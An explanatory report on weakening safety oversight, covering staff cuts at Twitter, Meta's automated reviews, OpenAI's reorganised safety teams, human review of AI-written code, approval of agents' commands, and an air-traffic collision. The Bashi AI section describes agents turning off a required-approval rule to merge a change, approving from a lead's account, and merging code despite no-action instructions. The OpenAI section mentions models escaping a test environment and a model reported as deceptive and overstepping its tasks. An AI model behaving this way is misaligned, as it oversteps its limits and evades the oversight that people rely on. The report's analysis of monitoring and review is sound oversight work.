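Online platforms and AI developers can usually cut or reorganise their safety staff without outside permission, whereas an airline needs a regulator's approval to fly with fewer pilots. The public often learns about these decisions from a leaked memo, and news reports tend to use the same words for very different changes.

A company may dismiss safety staff. It may dissolve a safety team and move its members to other jobs, which can end the work they did together. It may divide a team's duties among the groups that build the products, so that reviewers report to the people whose work they review. It may also hand the review to software, with or without dismissing the reviewers. How much protection the company gives up depends on who can still block a release, whom that person reports to, and how many people are left to review.

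### Twitter after the takeover

Twitter, now called X, is the clearest case of dismissals. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon dismissed about half of its staff, saying that it was losing more than $4 million a day. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to obtain exact figures for the safety staff. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares the figures for the day before the takeover with those for a date seven months later.

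| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter cut its trust and safety staff, who protect users from abuse, by 30% overall. It cut its own employees much more deeply than its contractors, and engineers most of all. Losing engineers may do little harm at first, because the tools they built keep working until abusers learn to get around them. Twitter also disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022 and did not replace it.

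Twitter became slower to respond to user reports of hateful conduct. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages is more serious, because Twitter had no automated tools to detect hate there and relied entirely on user reports.

In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that the cuts "coincided" with the slower responses. The word is well chosen, because part of the delay may have come from extra work. Reports of hateful conduct arrived about 23% faster after the takeover, according to the regulator's figures for Australia. Twitter's decisions changed less than its speed. It upheld 0.86% of reports before the takeover and 0.75% afterwards.

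Hateful posts seem to have become more common. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation cited by eSafety, found that the weekly number of antisemitic tweets in English roughly doubled. But Twitter also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, and gave them no extra scrutiny. Its owner wanted looser rules, which would probably have led to more abuse even with the old staff, so these figures can't show how much of the increase came from the staff cuts.

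### Meta's automated risk review

Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments changed who decides on a launch. Until 2025, risk reviewers had to approve a new feature before it went out to users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that a product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but usually only if the product team asks.

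According to The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*, Meta announced in an internal post that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches and that product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable. Executives thought privacy reviews had slowed the company down. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, and that self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

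Meta rejects this description. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the company's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write down in advance the decisions that need no discussion, such as rules for deleting data, and software applies them to each product. Anything the software flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person.

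Automating product reviews is defensible for routine requirements, because software will apply a deletion rule to the ten-thousandth product as consistently as to the first, which few people would. Automated review is weaker on problems that nobody foresaw. No rule exists to flag them, and a product team that has not recognised a risk will not mention it in a questionnaire or ask for a human review. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argues that a reviewer has to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as how it works.

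Meta's assurance that it automates only low-risk decisions is also hard to check. According to documents seen by NPR, the company was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. A change in a sensitive area can be low-risk, but somebody has to recognise that it is, and that judgement used to be part of the reviewers' job.

In October 2025, about five months after NPR's report, Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff in a memo that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. He did not say how many jobs were going, and outsiders can't tell what share of its reviewers Meta cut without knowing how many it had before.

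*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes the system as it stood the following March. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases software does a first pass and experts double-check it, and the goal is for manual review to become "the fallback". Protti does not give an error rate or say how closely the experts look. They could be assessing the product afresh or only glancing at the software's answer, and the experience of hospital nurses suggests that busy people gradually come to do the second.

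Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. If auditors re-examined 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and found no serious mistakes, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of such mistakes was below one in 1,000. At two hours per approval, three or four people could do this in a year. But they would have to examine the products themselves, because an auditor who reads only the questionnaire will miss whatever the product team left out.

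Some checks on Meta's product teams remain. Its European headquarters in Ireland still makes the decisions for the European Union, and an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required privacy reviews since 2012. An independent board committee also oversees privacy and product compliance. It meets at least quarterly, which is often enough to question how the system works but too seldom to catch problems with a particular launch.

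### Replacing content moderators with software

Moderators review users' posts and can remove them, while risk reviewers assess what the company builds. Replacing moderators with software affects millions of small decisions about posts, but it doesn't change who can delay a product release, because moderators don't have that power.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years to find scams, illegal content and other severe violations (Meta, 2026). RTÉ reported that Meta would also rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*.

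The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that software was handling about half of review tasks by June and that Meta was aiming for 90% by the end of the year. The 90% refers to tasks, not staff as the headline says. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the Financial Times, adds that the target applies only to some types of content and that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says that the software does the job better.

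*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the software struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English.

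Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the software makes 30% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for four-fifths of decisions, but 55% more in the rest. The software would then make 13% fewer mistakes overall, but users in the remaining languages would be much worse off. Meta could settle the matter by publishing its results for each language.

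Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may have learned the reviewers' habitual mistakes along with their skills. As Meta cuts reviewers, it will also have fewer new human decisions to compare the models with. A platform that wants to know whether its moderation is getting worse needs to keep some skilled reviewers solely to check it.

There is little evidence of harm from sources outside Meta. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly average rose about sixfold. But the count depends on who knows about the group, and it does not show which takedowns were wrong.

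In another failure in 2026, attackers used an AI support tool to reset passwords on Instagram, affecting 20,225 accounts according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. News reports have mentioned the breach alongside Meta's plans to replace staff. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska attributes the breach to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. An employee handling the request might have noticed the mismatch, but there is no public evidence that staff cuts caused the flaw, so the breach probably should not be counted among their effects.

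*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had not performed as well as the company had hoped.

In October 2024 Reuters reported that TikTok was also dismissing several hundred people in Malaysia, most of them moderators. In August 2025 the company put hundreds of trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk. TikTok said automated systems already removed more than 80% of the posts that broke its rules, and later put the figure at 85%. That percentage counts only posts TikTok found and removed, so it excludes violations it missed. The posts that software could not handle are also likely to be the difficult ones.

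### OpenAI's safety teams

At OpenAI, the main changes have been to teams and reporting lines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes three teams that the company has dissolved since 2024. Whether it dissolved a fourth is disputed.

| Team | Its main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both of its leaders left |
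| AGI Readiness | Advice on how ready OpenAI and the world were for very powerful AI | It ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission inside and outside it | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, after 16 months |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause a catastrophe | The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

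None of the first three teams was responsible for approving releases, so dissolving them did not remove a review layer. OpenAI did lose research and advice, and perhaps some people willing to argue with management. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got it. The team may therefore have lost much of its capacity before OpenAI dissolved it.

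In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left the company. Saachi Jain temporarily replaced Heidecke. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

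A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported on Preparedness. The report attracted attention because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for each subject all reported to Jain.

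Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally reported that the team had been closed and mentioned "staff cuts". Engadget later apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI systems.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, with no separate head of Preparedness above them. If Jain coordinates the specialists herself, the change is a consolidation, and she may have too little time for both jobs. If nobody coordinates them, OpenAI could miss risks that combine several subjects, such as a model that can plan an attack on a laboratory's computers and use what it finds there.

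Even when the Preparedness team was fully staffed, OpenAI's leaders made the final decisions on releases. Under the framework the company published in 2023, the team supplied evidence and an internal advisory group made recommendations. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could also delay a release. The committee can use that power well only if it learns of bad test results, and the people who produce those results now work in an organisation that also develops the models.

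### Shorter tests and changes at other developers

A safety team can keep all its members and still do less if the company gives it less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save months of work on known dangers, but it helps less with capabilities that nobody has thought to test for.

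Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven, mostly through reassignments during a reorganisation. It had helped product designers apply the rules written by Microsoft's separate Office of Responsible AI, which the company kept.

Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed new AI projects against the company's principles, and moved most of its members to the trust and safety department. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had left the already small safety team at xAI, Musk's AI company. Resignations like these can shrink a team as much as layoffs if the company does not hire replacements.

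In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The company argued that stopping would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. The staff who test Anthropic's models kept their jobs but lost a commitment they could have cited when asking for a delay.

### Embedded or independent

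Companies that put safety staff inside research or product groups argue that problems are cheaper to fix early. A reviewer who works with the designers can steer them away from a bad idea before anyone has built it, while one who sees the finished product a week before launch can do little except approve it or start a dispute. Meta has privacy staff in its product groups for this reason, and product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks, twice a year, planning their privacy work. The Next Web also points out that warnings sent to a central team can end up being filed and not acted on.

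Embedded staff are less independent because they depend on the group's managers for their pay and promotion, and they come to share the group's assumptions. NASA's safety staff at Marshall had this problem before the *Challenger* launch. Having nobody in the role is worse still. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager before the Tempe crash.

The formulas for dependence show how a reviewer's knowledge of the product trades off against independence from the product team. Suppose an embedded reviewer who knows the product well misses only 10% of problems overall, while an outsider misses 30%. The reviewer's job is to catch problems that the product team has already missed. An outsider with low dependence on the team catches 67% of these, while an embedded reviewer with high dependence catches only 45%, despite missing fewer problems overall. But if working closely with the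 team creates only moderate dependence, the embedded reviewer catches 77% and is the better choice.

Nobody has measured these numbers at an AI company, and they probably vary with the kind of problem. An embedded engineer is well placed to notice a technical flaw but less likely to question whether the product should exist. A company can embed staff to find problems early and still leave the release decision to someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date. Meta had something like this arrangement before 2025, but then made release decisions less independent of the people responsible for launches.

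### Decisions to slow down

Safety staff at OpenAI have so far kept some power to stop projects, which critics of the reorganisations predicted they would lose. In early August 2026, the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a major release planned for October. Jain said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Both decisions came after the merger with research.

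This is evidence for Chen's argument that embedded safety staff can influence decisions, but it is not a hard test of their independence. The Wall Street Journal reported that the shelved model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. Customers would not want such a model either, so shelving it served both safety and commercial interests. Independence matters most when a model is profitable and popular and the evidence of danger is still ambiguous.

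Anthropic's delay is a better example of a company accepting a cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The decision, which no incident had forced, came nine months after the company dropped its pledge. This suggests that the attitude of the person in charge can matter more than a formal rule. But an attitude can change when competition increases or someone else takes the job, and nobody outside the company could then hold it to the earlier practice.

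### What outsiders cannot see

The public hears about the models that companies hold back, but not about the warnings that managers reject. If a safety team asked for ten delays last year and got one, the company could announce that delay and look the same from outside as a company whose team asked for one and got it. To judge how much authority safety staff have, outsiders would need to know how often the staff objected and what happened after each objection.

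No AI developer discussed here regularly publishes how many people test its models for dangerous abilities, how long they had to test each release, or who can overrule them. Job titles are a poor substitute for this information because a company can count an engineer as safety staff even if they spend most of the week on other work.

Much of what is known about Meta and OpenAI comes from leaked documents and anonymous employees. People who dislike a change are more likely to contact a reporter than people who think it is working well, while the companies' own statements are biased in its favor. Both Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes and its employees' accounts of skeleton teams are hard to assess without the underlying data.

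Twitter's staffing figures are much better because the law required the company to provide them. Even so, eSafety extended the deadline twice, and several answers that arrived on time were incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant. The regulator formally found that Twitter had not complied, although the company later supplied some of the missing information.

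## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents' actions

Human review can become ineffective even if no one cuts a job or changes a rule. Software teams run this risk now that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write much of their code. Each change may still have a colleague's approval on record, even if the colleague read only part of it or let another agent approve it.

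### Ordinary code review

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as pull requests. Automated tests run on each change, and a colleague reads the edited lines and either approves them or asks for corrections. Somebody then merges the change into the program. Many teams set GitHub, where they store their code, to block a merge until someone other than the author has approved the change.

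*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge of the code and helps train newcomers. Reviewing is tiring, and large changes make it harder. When people wrote all the code, reviewers could mostly keep up because writing a change usually took longer than reading it.

Agents have removed that limit. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

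### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and finished in 11 days. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

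The original had 535,496 lines, so Claude translated about 49,000 a day. At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need more than 120 hours to read one day's output. Fifteen people reading for eight hours a day would have fallen slightly behind. The change that Sumner finally merged added just over a million lines, which would take one person more than a year to read full-time.

Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original but relied mainly on two other checks. The first was Bun's existing test suite, which people had built over years to test the old version and which makes more than a million checks on each operating system. The suite was written in a third language, so it did not depend on the new code. Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

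For the second check, two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This resembles a nurse's blind check of a dose. The reviewers caught serious bugs, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice.

At least 19 new faults still got past both checks. In one, a line of code both tested a result and did necessary work. The old language ran that line in every version of the program, but the new one dropped it from the version that users received. The line looked almost the same in both languages, and the version that developers use for testing worked. In another, Claude left a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

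This is a good result for a million new lines, especially as the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But the count of 19 includes only what people had noticed by July. Bun was also unusually easy to check, because the old version defined what the new one should do. A team building something new has no such reference. If an agent misunderstands what the customer wants and also writes the tests, incorrect code can pass all of them.

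### How reviewers' habits change

Teams are more likely to receive a steady stream of small changes than to merge a million lines at once. Most of the changes are fine, and a reviewer who has approved the last 50 may look less closely at the next one.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, probably because of longer queues.

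Reviewers may have approved the agents' code more often because they learned it was good. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, and the agents received updates during the study. But approval rose much more with each reviewer's experience than with the date, so better agents are unlikely to be the whole cause. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. Reviewers probably became less attentive, though the study can't show how many bugs they missed as a result.

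However, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a project can review more of its changes while giving each one less attention.

How much independent review agents' code gets also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined them was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer can spot the agent's coding mistakes, but will probably miss a mistake in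 their own instructions.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes that a person had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied agent-written changes to popular projects. Among those with any recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 59% and people alone had reviewed 10%. Maintainers sometimes read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures understate human attention by an unknown amount.

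When people do review AI-generated code, they may work harder than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Findings conflict on whether agents' changes draw more comments than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they drew slightly more, while Agarwal and colleagues found that they drew fewer.

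### Approvals that nobody can trace

At Bashi AI, a small London company that makes software for credit funds, code review had become partly a formality. The company was preparing for a security audit. It required every change merged into the main version to have a passing test and an approval from someone other than the author. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, reports that all 263 merges by the team between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this rule.

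For 71 of the changes, the only valid approval was Manji's as technical lead, and an agent had submitted it from Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which. In at least 57 of the 71 cases, an agent had also worked on the change, so an auditor would see two people involved when there may have been none.

The company's two other engineers approved the remaining 192, also without reading everything. One told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided. The engineer still does real work in this process, but a person who checks only what an agent found will tend to miss what it overlooked. Both engineers thought their reviews had been most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One found that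 a test that had passed in the automated check failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer.

GitHub's record also omits any conditions that a reviewer attaches to an approval. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure, and the team merged both without the fix.

The agents could also turn off the approval rule, because the account they used had permission to change it. In late September, before the rule was firmly in force, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Earlier, an agent instructed to do research and take no action had merged two changes. Manji argues that none of these weaknesses is new, since people have always shared passwords and skipped steps, but agents exploited them many times a day.

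### Approving an agent's actions

People also supervise AI agents while the agents work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running most commands on a user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

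Many users have voluntarily stopped approving each of an agent's actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

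That strategy works well when an agent has misunderstood a task, because the user can stop and correct it, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second. Some interruptions are also unrelated to safety. In 17% of cases, people stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out how well people catch dangerous commands. While each tester did coding work with the agent, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Anthropic then tested auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions, on the same commands. The following breakdown is inferred from Anthropic's published totals.

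| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The testers did worse as they got used to approving requests. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the automated check did not get worse.

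Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams in August 2026, which removed the human approver from most commands. By these figures, removing the person would have only slightly increased the number of dangerous commands that got through, from 110 with both checks to 116. Removing the automated check and keeping the person would have let through 910.

The company sells the product. The testers were not risking their own work, and people with a real database to lose might have been more careful. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Comparing the two also requires knowing how often auto mode blocks safe commands.

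Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

The experiment fairly tests how a person handles dozens of requests in a row, which almost anyone would do badly. People seem to engage more when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, although many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

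### Does a reviewing model fail independently?

An automated reviewer can read every line of a change without tiring, even when no person has time to finish it. It will often catch more faults than a tired colleague who skims. Whether it can replace a second check depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first check.

Anthropic's experiment is a rare measurement of how often a person and an automated check miss the same dangerous commands. The testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught six. This exceeds the level that nuclear engineers' handbook formula defines as "high dependence". Some of the dangerous commands were probably hard for both to distinguish from harmless ones.

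Two copies of the same model have more in common than a person and a machine do because they learned from the same data. When one copy reviews another's code, it may well miss the same errors that the author missed. Withholding the author's reasoning, as Sumner did, keeps it from misleading the reviewer, but the reviewer still has the same knowledge as the author. The reviewers caught bugs in Bun, so the copies did not always fail together. But most of the faults that escaped came from code that looked the same in both languages and behaved differently, and any number of similar reviewers might miss such errors.

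Sumner did not publish how many bugs each reviewer found that the other missed, so nobody outside the project can tell how much the second reviewer added. A team could measure this by planting known bugs and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches. A second model from another company might add more. Running the program on real data would probably add more still, since it provides information that neither model had.

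When one tired person approves a bad command, the harm is usually limited to one project, but a blind spot in a popular automated check affects everyone who uses it. The check's maker can also fix the blind spot for everyone at once. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

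### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon may have restored a human check on AI-assisted code after its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from paying. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff.

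Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Internal documents suggest that the review was not completely routine. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report that Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. According to the Financial Times, an early version of one document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but this reference was deleted before the meeting. Treadwell may have proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, or reporters may have misread a narrower plan. Amazon had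 cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though there is no public evidence that the cuts contributed to the outages.

After an outage at its cloud business, AWS, in December 2025, Amazon said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. It denied that an AI agent had caused the outage. The Stack noted that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer.

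A senior engineer might well have prevented the incident Amazon describes by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Neither the AI tool nor the engineer who trusted it knew this, and the change itself did not show it. But senior engineers have little time to spare. At 400 lines an hour, one who reviews code for two hours a day can read about 800 lines, as many as the Bun project produced in under 40 seconds at its fastest. If every AI-assisted change needed sign-off, the sign-off would soon become a formality. Limiting the rule to the most critical systems, where Treadwell reportedly wanted the extra friction, would give reviewers a chance to read what they sign.

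## Warning signs that redundancy is eroding

An employer can lose a second check without cutting a job, as software teams do when reviewers approve code they have not read. To notice this early, employers need leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident happens. The table lists twelve signs in four groups. Each sign can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
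|---|---|---|
| *In the reasoning* | | |
| Past success is the main argument for the cut | Read the proposal and list any evidence other than the accident record | A record earned without the second person can be good evidence |
| Critics must prove danger | For each objection, note what evidence managers asked of each side | Some objections are weak or mainly protect jobs |
| *In the staffing* | | |
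| Combined posts become routine | Share of hours in which one person held both posts, from sign-on records | One person may be enough when there is little to do |
| Vacancies stay open | Days each safety post has been empty, compared with other posts | The employer may have trouble hiring for every post |
| Managers keep renewing temporary waivers | Number of waivers past their original end date | The count falls if managers rewrite the rule to allow the exception |
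| *In the work* | | |
| Staff record checks they have not done | Watch a sample of checks, or plant known errors | People check more carefully when they know someone is watching |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Share of items they reject, and share of planted errors they catch | Good work also earns approval |
| Reviews get shorter | Median time per review, for items of similar size | Reviewers may have become more skilled or have better tools |
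| Backlogs grow | Number and age of items waiting | Staff may be reporting more problems, and hurried reviews can make a backlog vanish |
| *In the flow of information* | | |
| People report fewer near misses | Compare voluntary reports with automatic recordings | The work may have become safer |
| Safety staff leave, or report to the people they check | Turnover compared with other departments, and reporting lines | People also leave for better pay, and embedded staff may find problems earlier |
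| Safety functions have no named owner | List each function and ask who does it and who covers absences | The named person may have no time for it |

Most of these measurements use records that employers already keep, but somebody has to look at them. Uber, for example, filmed its test-car operators but rarely watched the video.

### The Reagan National collision

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, approaching Washington from Wichita with 64 people on board, collided with an Army Black Hawk carrying a crew of three. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a published helicopter route. The tower had one controller position for airplanes taking off and landing and another for helicopters. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, found that the tower had combined the two positions at 3:40 p.m. One person was still doing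 both jobs when the aircraft collided.

The controller needed gaps between arrivals on the main runway, so he asked Flight 5342 to land instead on runway 33, where the approach path crossed the helicopter route. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. Their instructor said he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at the lights of a different aircraft.

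An automatic alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. The controller again asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but one of its pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter was supposed to stay below 200 feet, but its altimeter was probably reading about 100 feet too low.

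Combining the positions had become routine. The supervisor called it "standard" and did not think conditions called for a second controller. Thirteen minutes before the collision, the controller had ten aircraft on his frequency, five of them helicopters, though the supervisor recalled the tower handling one helicopter at a time. The controller later said he had begun to feel "a little overwhelmed" and had thought about asking to split the positions, but then a helicopter left. Ninety seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft. Splitting the positions would have left him with seven, and three qualified controllers were in the building on a break.

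The tower had also dropped the record-keeping requirements that would have made this sign easy to measure. In June 2023 it stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined or separated the positions, and a year later it stopped requiring them to give a reason. The NTSB concluded that these changes made supervisors less likely to weigh the risks.

One of the airport's safeguards depended on habit. Controllers usually told helicopters to wait when an airplane was landing on runway 33, but no procedure required this. An Army pilot who had flown the route about 200 times said the tower had held him every time he neared the path of an airplane landing there. Assigning a job to specific people did not guarantee that it got done, either. An FAA order made certain directors responsible for reviewing helicopter route charts every year, but the FAA could not document any such review of the Washington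 chart.

Near misses had been common for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Many encounters were harmless because the pilots were keeping apart by eye. But in 85 encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other.

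Radar data show 348 encounters between 2018 and early 2025 in which helicopters on the two river routes came within 500 feet of airplanes. The people involved reported far fewer. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters, and the Army brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. The Army's lack of reports did not mean the routes were safe. The FAA had the radar data but had not used it to track such encounters.

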